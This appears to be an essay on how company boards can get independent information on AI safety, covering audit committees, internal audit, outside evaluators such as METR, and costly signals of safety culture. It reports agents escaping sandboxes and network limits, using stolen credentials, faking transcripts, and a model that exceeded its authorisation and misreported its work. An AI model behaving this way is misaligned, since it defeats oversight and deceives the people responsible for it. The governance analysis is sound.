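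Under Section 204 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an auditor who has discussed with management other permitted ways to treat an item must tell the audit committee what they were, what difference they would make, and which one the auditor prefers. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI's directors would have received all three of METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the reason they differed.

Anthropic is now a listed company, so it needs an audit committee of this kind for its accounts. An Anthropic accountant who thinks the company has overstated its revenue therefore has a legal route to independent directors, but a researcher who thinks a hacking test was too easy has only the company-run channel that California's SB 53 requires. Delaware law would let a board pass a resolution giving its safety committee the same powers over safety auditors, complaints and advisers that the audit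 committee has for the accounts.

The board could not copy the accounting standards so easily. A financial auditor compares a company's figures with detailed rules that other auditors also use, and a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. An auditor can say with some confidence whether a developer ran the tests it promised and kept to its safety framework, but has to use judgement to decide whether those tests and that framework are strict enough. A board could easily take a clean audit opinion to mean that they are strict enough, when it means only that the developer followed them. Timing also matters more than in accounting, because a company cannot undo the release of a dangerous model the way it can correct last year's accounts.

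Even in accounting, a board's audit committee may not learn what its auditor knows. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, an executive at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, wrote a letter raising concerns about its accounts. He then told the auditor, Ernst & Young, about transactions that temporarily took about $50 billion off the balance sheet. According to the examiner whom the bankruptcy court later appointed, Ernst & Young met Lehman's audit committee the next day and did not mention this. The committee had hired the auditor and was entitled to hear from it first. Ernst & Young denied wrongdoing. A safety committee should probably ask its auditors at every meeting what staff have told them since the last one.

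### Internal audit

Internal auditors are company employees who check the company's controls and report to the board, not to the managers they check. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, to AI developers. Research and product teams would form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists in the second line would support and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, would check whether the other two were doing their jobs. The board would get estimates of how large a risk was from a chief risk officer, and the head of internal audit would advise it on how far to trust them.

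Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's own tests may mislead. The developer may not test for some abilities. Results from a laboratory may not predict what a model does elsewhere. The people who run the tests often built the model, and they may play down worrying results because they want to release it. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, which will not be enough if the model can deceive its testers. Internal auditors could examine how the team chose its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also scrutinise promises to pause, because a pause is very expensive and staff therefore have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

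Auditors can do much of this work without a theory of AI risk. Suppose management tells the board that staff answered every serious alert within 30 minutes, and the auditors check 60 alerts chosen at random. If staff answered 5% of alerts late, the auditors have a 95% chance of finding at least one late response, but if staff answered only 1% late, the chance is 45%. Random checks can therefore expose sloppy reporting, but they are unlikely to find a single event that someone has hidden.

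Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise bad practice. The telecoms company WorldCom shows both the danger of capture and the value of letting auditors bypass management. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit there, investigated entries that made the company look far more profitable than it was. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was behind the entries and was also her day-to-day boss, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and within weeks WorldCom announced that it had misreported $3.8 billion. A less determined auditor might have agreed to wait. To depend less on such courage, a board can reserve for itself the power to appoint, pay and dismiss the head of internal audit, and can bar that person from moving straight into a product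 job.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a company's models, of the technical systems around them, and of its governance. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but is expensive, can delay releases, and goes out of date quickly as models and attacks change. Audits of systems such as monitoring, access controls and incident response stay valid for longer, and conventional security auditors can do much of the work. Audits of governance, such as who can override a safeguard, cost the least and stay valid the longest.

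The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for starting an audit with the systems. OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not run on the evaluations in question, and its teams did not pass warnings to one another. Both failures were visible without expertise in machine learning, but an audit that examined only the model would probably have missed them.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire outside ones, or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive material without relying only on its own staff. The auditors' access can range from policies and organisation charts to incident records, interviews, logs and code. An auditor who sees only the policies can judge whether they are good, but not whether the company follows them. A company can protect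 secrets by letting auditors read the logs only in a secure room or for a limited time.

The usual annual audit would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of one major release about every 110 days, so a company that audited its testing once a year could release three models between audits. Quarterly checks of the main controls, plus a quick review after any serious incident, would fit that pace better.

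The Accord calls for each signatory to set up an internal team to check its controls. The team would be an internal audit function in Schuett's sense only if it were independent of senior management and reported to the board. If the head of research set the team leader's bonus, the directors would again be getting management's account.

### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to have very little independence. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect release decisions.

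METR's position at Anthropic is now much stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. METR does not accept payment for this kind of work, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their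 models).

These terms were soon tested in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe much of the missing material in general terms. It also warned that a lot of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to take METR's reading of it largely on trust.

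Anthropic's directors do not have to rely on the redacted version of METR's report. A competitor could exploit the redacted evidence, but directors owe the company confidentiality, and section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute lets them inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. They could ask METR for a private briefing on everything it had to leave out. NDTV's account of the terms covers METR's right to publish but mentions no right to report to the directors. The agreement should include that right and require the full report to reach the board's safety and risk committee no later than it reaches the managers who propose the redactions.

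Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on the danger that its models might automate AI research. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then reviewed a set of planned changes and published both versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences. A director who received only the corrected risk report would not have known that management's original argument was too weak.

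SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, has a weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and NDTV places it in the lowest of three tiers of access, where evaluators have a narrow scope and need Anthropic's approval to publish. But SecureBio's principles call for it to publish an independent report alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Anthropic let it publish a pilot review of the previous report and has said it will consider wider access after the current review. Starting with limited access is normal, but the prospect of more gives SecureBio a reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic.

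Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also due to work as an evaluator. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, and treats financial independence as part of the job. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so the directors should find out how much the partnership is worth to Accenture.

### METR at OpenAI

In August 2026 METR had much less freedom at OpenAI. Fortune reported that OpenAI itself asked METR to look into the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI at first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. It also set the period they were to examine, according to Redwood Research's summary.

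The investigators could not question the research prototype that was mainly responsible for the incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The agents' transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyse them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the incident. In one case the analysis understated plainly malicious behaviour by an agent that had used stolen credentials. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were faked. An auditor who checks management's figures against the original logs therefore also has to ask whether a model could have altered those logs.

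OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR said the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and could refuse METR access after the next incident. A third pointed out that OpenAI had at least extended the visit when the first two days were not enough.

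The critics are right about the terms, but the report was still useful. It gave the public a second account, from people who had seen the evidence, of how the agents had cooperated. The narrow scope did more damage than the redactions. OpenAI's staff first saw the message board in May, but the investigators concentrated on July, so they could not establish why nobody had acted on the warning.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have commissioned the work itself, starting in May, and had the report addressed to its chair. Instead, OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and METR's work "informed its own analysis", according to OpenAI's technical report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July, about a month before METR's own report came out, the group had already urged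 developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A board could go further and decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to qualify.

The table compares these arrangements with a financial audit. A company that can redact a report has to see it before publication, so Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the last column.

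| Source | Who hires it | Who sets the scope | What it may see | Who can edit the report | Who receives it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor of a listed US company | The audit committee | Law and auditing standards | Financial records and controls | The auditor alone | The audit committee |
| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes | The company, ideally through the board | An audit plan the board approves | In principle, everything | The head of internal audit | The board |
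| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Anthropic can redact; METR can object publicly | Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for one chapter of a report | Less than METR | Anthropic must approve publication | Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Transcripts and staff, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact | OpenAI |

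Outside evaluators can also compare companies, which no internal auditor can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A director at any of the four could ask METR whether the company's incidents were worse than its rivals', though METR would have to answer without revealing the rivals' secrets.

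### Audits under state law

So far, outside evaluators have examined frontier developers only by invitation. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of these developers from 2028, so a company will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by inviting no one. The auditor may still not be independent of management, and directors will gain little if executives choose the auditor and receive the report first. A board subject to the law could give both jobs to its safety committee, as Sarbanes-Oxley gives them to the audit committee for financial audits. The board should also ask whether the auditor will judge the company's safety framework or only its compliance with that framework.

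California's registry of AI auditors would help a board find candidates, but a listing shows only that a firm meets the registry's conditions. Until the profession agrees on standards, a board committee will have to examine an auditor's past work, and perhaps ask METR or a government institute whether the auditor's methods are sound.

### What directors can arrange themselves

The simplest independent source is an adviser who works for the committee. For the SSC this might be one or two researchers who read every important test report, attend technical meetings and work for no one else at OpenAI. The committee would also need its own lawyer, since the company's general counsel works with the chief executive every day. The advisers and the lawyer need a budget that management cannot cut, because a committee is not independent in practice if it has to ask the finance chief for money before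 it can question other executives.

Private meetings with safety staff cost almost nothing. The chair should choose whom to meet, preferably picking some people at random, and hold the meetings every month whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the chair holds them only during a crisis, everyone will see whoever attends as a possible informant. Routine meetings let an engineer mention an incident, such as an agent reaching the internet, without first having to decide that it is worth going over a manager's head.

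Directors should also require a written dissent with every recommendation to train, deploy or release a model. Somebody with no stake in the decision would set out the best case against the recommendation in a page or two, and the board would send back any recommendation that arrived without one. The dissent could easily become a formality, with a junior employee writing a few mild objections. To make that less likely, the committee can choose the writer itself, give that person a week and full access to the evidence, and hear from them before management speaks. If the writer still cannot find a strong objection, that is mildly reassuring.

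Departing staff know things that the remaining staff may not, and they have less reason to hold back because they no longer need a promotion. The committee's lawyer could call everyone who leaves a safety or security team, and a random sample of other leavers, within two weeks and again six months later. The lawyer could ask what they would have told the board if they had been sure of keeping their jobs, and who else the board should speak to. These calls would recover some of the concerns that the board stops hearing when worried people resign. Some leavers will be bitter and others will be mistaken, so the committee should treat their answers as leads to check. Ilya Sutskever's memo shows what can happen when directors don't check the claims they receive.

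For urgent concerns, staff need a whistleblowing line that bypasses executives. An outside firm could run it and send each report to the committee's chair and lawyer at the same time, without a manager screening it first. Schuett suggests internal audit as another contact point, because employees may trust it more than units that answer to management. The chair can test the line by submitting an invented complaint and timing how long it takes to arrive.

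### How OpenAI silenced its former staff

For years OpenAI at least partly blocked one of these channels. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April because he had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign. He estimated his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

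Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, in which case he would still be an unreliable source on the subject. OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested equity, and released them from their non-disparagement promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Anthropic acknowledged that July that some of its own exit agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

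The agreements would have made exit interviews with directors nearly useless, because someone who had signed might reasonably fear losing their savings over frank criticism of the chief executive, even to a director. A director could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by asking for the standard exit agreement and reading it.

Under SB 53, developers can no longer use contracts or policies to stop employees who work on catastrophic risk from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to colleagues who can investigate it. But this ban covers only those employees and dangers, and a researcher who thinks the board is receiving misleading summaries may not know whether that counts as a substantial danger. Boards can remove the doubt by adding a sentence to every employment, severance and consulting contract saying that nothing in the contract limits what the person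 may tell a director.

### Cost, leaks, trust and the shortage of people

Independent advice would cost little compared with the work it examines. If a safety committee spent $10 million a year on advisers, lawyers and outside tests, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer just large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* noted METR's estimate that it had used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI. Delay could cost much more. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, a two-week audit before each release takes up 13% of the cycle. Auditors can shorten the delay by working alongside the developers from the start, though they must then take care to stay independent of the team.

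Leaks are a more serious objection, because each person with access to secrets is another target for spies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as codenames for unreleased models and separate copies of METR's code that only the people on an evaluation can open. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes barriers between the embedded team and the rest of METR. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

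Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may also need to keep its test questions secret from the developer, since a test loses its value once the developer has seen it. Directors can avoid part of the problem by having evaluators work on the company's own machines and brief the committee in person.

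Executives may also feel that the board is spying on them. This objection has some force, because in Adams and Ferreira's model a chief executive who expects tougher monitoring may share less. But that matters less if the directors have other sources. Managers might also put fewer doubts in writing once they know that auditors will read everything, and no rule can fully prevent that. Routine checks help more than secret ones. In 2023 OpenAI's directors gathered evidence through a disappearing email because they had no accepted way to check what Altman told them, and this damaged trust far more than a regular audit would have.

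The hardest problem is finding enough people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If the company produced 1,000 relevant documents a week and each evaluator could read 50 properly, the team would read 30% of them. But small teams do well with narrow questions. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in October METR and Redwood each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

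Many of the qualified people also know one another. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano of the SSC founded. If the committee hired METR, he would be well placed to judge its work, but he and METR might share the same blind spots. Because there are few specialists, a board can reserve them for questions that need their expertise, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, and have an experienced bank auditor check simpler matters, such as whether the monitoring was switched on.

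## Costly signals as a test of safety culture

Independent sources can help a board find out what has already happened at a company, but directors also need to predict what its people will do the next time a safety problem threatens a launch. The person who answered the online question about OpenAI's directors suggested asking for costly signals that a company has a healthy culture of assessing risks and discussing which risks are acceptable. They gave no examples, so a board would have to work out for itself which actions count as signals and how much each one proves.

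### Why assurances carry so little information

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that the speaker gives up nothing to send and the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such messages can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose that a model's safety is a score from 0 to 100, that every score is equally likely, and that only the executives know it. The board wants to give the model exactly as much freedom as its score deserves, while the executives always want 10 points more. If the board believed any number they reported, executives whose model scored 50 would report 60. The board would learn to discount their reports, the executives would exaggerate further, and the board would soon learn nothing from precise numbers.

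Vaguer statements can still be credible. In the simplest version of the model, with a gap of 10 points, executives can credibly say whether the score is above or below 30, but nothing more exact. The board grants 15 points of freedom if it hears "below" and 65 if it hears "above", the middle of each range. Executives with a score of exactly 30 want 40 points, which is halfway between the two grants, so they have no preference between the messages. Executives with any other score prefer to send the true one. If the gap is 25 points or more, the board can't believe any statement about the score.

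*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how a difficult action can be credible evidence of something people wouldn't believe from words alone. Employers can't see how productive applicants are, but productive people find it easier to get a degree. If a degree is worth the effort only for them, employers can infer productivity from it, even if the course taught nothing useful.

Helen Toner applied this idea to AI shortly before she helped to dismiss Sam Altman. She co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of costly signals published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. She and Altman had clashed over the paper before his dismissal. It treated Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, as a costly signal of restraint.

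### When a signal separates companies

An action distinguishes committed companies from uncommitted ones if

cost to a committed company < benefit of being believed < cost to an uncommitted company

Suppose being believed to be committed to safety is worth 10 to a company, and delaying a launch costs a committed company 4 and an uncommitted one 14. The committed company gains 6 by delaying. The uncommitted one would lose 4, so it launches on time, and a director can tell the two apart. A policy document that costs either company 1 leaves both 9 ahead, so both will write one and the director learns nothing from it.

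An action can distinguish a company committed to safety from an uncommitted one only if its net cost differs between them. If the net cost is the same, either both companies will take the action or neither will. A high cost doesn't guarantee a difference. For example, a delay might cost either company 14 in lost sales. The committed company values the several weeks of safety work it gains at 10, so its net cost is 4. The uncommitted company places no value on that work, so its net cost is 14.

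A company can attract recruits if people believe it is committed to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Amodei wants them to copy it, which may well make the industry safer. But the more recruits a practice attracts, the more reason a company without that commitment has to adopt it, so the practice becomes weaker evidence of a safety culture.

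Costly signals also differ in when the company bears the cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study from international relations, distinguishes costs borne at the outset, costs incurred only if the sender breaks a promise, costs spread over instalments, and costs that the sender can later recover. Shelving a finished model is mostly a cost at the outset. Reserving computing power is a cost in instalments, and a company can quietly stop reserving it. A pledge imposes a cost only if the company breaks it and somebody notices and can penalise the company.

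Economists call it screening when the side that lacks information moves first, as a board does when it sets the test. A company that chooses its own signals will tend to pick ones that are easy for it to send, while a board can ask for something that an uncommitted company would hate to give up. But the test fails if the penalty for refusing is too large. If executives expect to lose jobs they value at 20 for refusing a delay, both committed and uncommitted executives will accept it, because they lose only 4 or 14 by doing so. The board gets its delay, which may be worth having, but doesn't learn which kind of executives it has.

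The board can learn how risky a chief executive believes an early launch to be by offering a choice in which either answer is acceptable. Suppose the early launch is worth $1 million to the executive, and the board will allow it only on condition that the executive forfeits $10 million in shares if a serious incident occurs within three years. An executive who puts the chance of an incident at 2% expects to lose $200,000, and accepts. One who puts it at 30% expects to lose $3 million, and chooses the later launch. Insurers use the same method when they offer cheaper policies to drivers who agree to pay more of any claim themselves. However, the choice reveals only what the executive believes, so an executive who sincerely underestimates the risk would also take the early launch.

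### What safety culture means and how to measure it

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiries into the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. An international advisory group used it in its first report on the accident that year, and in 1991 defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure nuclear safety issues get, as "an overriding priority", the attention they deserve.

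Early accounts mostly blamed the plant's operators, who had switched off safety systems to carry out a test. The group's revised report of 1992 gave more weight to the reactor's design and the institutions behind it. In 1983 engineers at another plant had seen that inserting the control rods, which should reduce a reactor's power, could briefly increase it. Nobody fixed the fault or made sure that Chernobyl's operators understood it. Safety culture therefore includes both the care people take in their own work and the shared habits that determine whether they raise risks and whether the organisation acts on them.

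Researchers usually measure these habits with surveys of "safety climate", which ask workers how much safety seems to matter where they work. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined many earlier studies. Teams whose members agreed that safety mattered had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of roughly −0.4. The correlation with individual workers' perceptions was much weaker, at roughly −0.1. A company-wide average could therefore hide a poor score in a team the board most needs to know about, such as the one that runs hacking tests.

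*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a second meta-analysis, found that past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen an accident tend to rate their workplace as less safe, so a low score at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack might have reflected the attack rather than a decline in the culture. The link between safety climate and injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Of the survey topics, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

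These studies concern workplaces such as factories, where injuries are common enough for researchers to check survey scores against them. No AI developer has caused a catastrophe of the kind directors most fear, so nobody knows whether developers with good scores are less likely to cause one. Scores can also rise because worried staff leave.

Culture also changes slowly. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), an essay about how AI companies could be ready to stop dangerous work, describes a group of five Iowa hospitals that reported a large fall in serious safety events over about eight years of deliberate effort. The essay's author wasn't sure whether to believe the figures. A director should be sceptical of an AI company that claims to have transformed its culture in a few months.

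### Seven signals a board could ask for

| Signal | What it costs the company | What a director can check | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delayed release | Sales and part of its lead over rivals | The original launch date and the reason for the change | Present an engineering delay as a safety decision |
| Reserved computing power | Research or sales that would have used it | Usage logs, against a fixed total | Widen the definition of safety work |
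| A safety veto with a record of use | Control over launch dates | Each use, and whether management respected it | Veto only projects that nobody wanted |
| Executive pay tied to safety | Little, unless executives sometimes lose the money | The contract and the payments | Choose easy targets |
| Publication of bad results | Reputation, and perhaps lawsuits | The time between discovery and publication | Publish small failures and leave out serious ones |
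| Funding for critics | Some money and possible embarrassment | Who chooses the recipients and who can end the grants | Choose mild critics |
| Anonymous staff surveys sent unedited to the board | Little money, but some control over what directors hear | The raw answers, from the outside firm that collected them | Word the questions gently or coach staff |

A veto that nobody has used is weak evidence of a safety culture. If someone has used one, directors should ask what happened afterward, including whether that person later got a promotion or a worse job. The essay on stopping dangerous work argues that everyone with power in an AI company, including engineers, should treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. It also warns that staff who don't know what they would do during a pause may fear for their jobs and press to resume. A director can easily check whether staff know by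 asking five engineers what they would work on if their training run stopped tomorrow.

Executive pay is easier to verify, but a company can easily tie it to the wrong measure. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, whose explosion in 2010 killed eleven people. The company still called 2010 its best year ever for safety performance and paid its executives safety bonuses, because its formula relied on the rate and potential severity of incidents across its whole fleet. An AI company could make the same mistake if it rewarded executives for a low average rate of misbehaviour across its models even though one model had attacked a hospital.

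The timing of a disclosure often matters more than its content. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic found its own three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs and announced them itself. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness, but it came nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, when every developer had reason to search its records.

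The staff survey probably gives a board the most useful evidence for the effort involved. It should give results for each team, show how many people declined to answer, and ask about events as well as attitudes. Loyalty is less likely to distort answers to "Has a manager asked you to soften a test result this year?" than to "Does the company take safety seriously?" The survey should also follow Beus and colleagues in asking what managers did the last time safety work threatened a deadline.

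### OpenAI's promise of computing power

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Computing power was scarce, so this looked like an expensive commitment.

By May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. His sources were anonymous, but Leike had written publicly that the team sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer he described the pledge as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources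 to safety work across the entire company.

His version covers much more than one team, so the company could meet it more easily by counting work it was already doing. The original wording was also weaker than it sounded, because 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be only 2% of the new total if that power grew tenfold.

OpenAI announced the pledge as a company decision, and the public doesn't know whether the board ever asked for usage figures. Governments were starting to discuss AI regulation at the time, and OpenAI wanted to recruit alignment researchers, so the benefits of publicity explain the announcement about as well as commitment does. Almost all the expense would have come from delivering the promised computing time, which directors could have tracked with one monthly figure, the share the team had used so far.

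### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI made a more tangible sacrifice after the Hugging Face attack when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned run. Work on products for customers continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research but gives no figure. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes the lost research time, which probably mattered more.

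OpenAI presented the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. But a company that cared only about itself would also have stopped, because the agents had taken control of one of its research clusters and the company was under scrutiny from officials and AI researchers. The announcement uses "we" throughout, so outsiders can't tell whether the executives or the Safety and Security Committee made the decision. OpenAI did put safety and alignment research first when it began to move paused work to more secure systems, which points towards real commitment.

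The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, its own test agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used.

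The second pause is somewhat better evidence of safety culture than the first because OpenAI's own monitor raised the alarm, although lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down and OpenAI had other incidents to explain that week. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor alerted staff within 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rules allow for the most serious alerts. Perhaps this alert was less serious, or staff contained the agent before they stopped the run. A director should ask why it took that long, because how closely staff follow such a rule is better evidence of the company's habits than the length of the pause that followed.

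### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and safe behaviour.

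OpenAI gave up an important upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the eve of its developer conference and the same day Anthropic launched a rival model. It sacrificed less than that timing suggests, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more new models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

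A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A company interested only in sales might also have held this model back, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its work.

News reports don't establish who made the final decision to shelve the model. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had voiced. If researchers objected and executives listened, that would be more encouraging than the decision itself. Directors could find out who first objected, how long management took to respond, and whether the model had failed a standard OpenAI wrote before the tests.

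### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge and later delays

OpenAI failed to keep a public promise, while Anthropic openly withdrew one and later slowed down when the promise no longer bound it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic replaced this requirement with public roadmaps and risk reports, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

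Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A pledge to pause is similarly useful because the company will want to break it when rivals are ahead. A company sincerely committed to safety could conclude that pausing alone would do more harm than good, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that Anthropic had stopped caring about safety. Even so, directors should give less weight to its next promise of this kind.

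Dropping the pledge hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat but removed the risk of an expensive halt. Earlier versions of the framework required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors presumably shared responsibility for the decision. Anthropic openly cited competition and the lack of federal regulation as reasons. The Pentagon was also threatening to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company relaxed its safeguards, but a source told reporters that the two matters were unrelated, according to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*.

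Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks as part of an effort to improve alignment and security. The pause came after the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed in July, which explain the decision at least as well as a general commitment to safety does. Anthropic did not disclose how much the pause cost or say whether its board had been involved.

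The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is more informative because no known incident forced it. The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some new models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei spoke of "costly delays".

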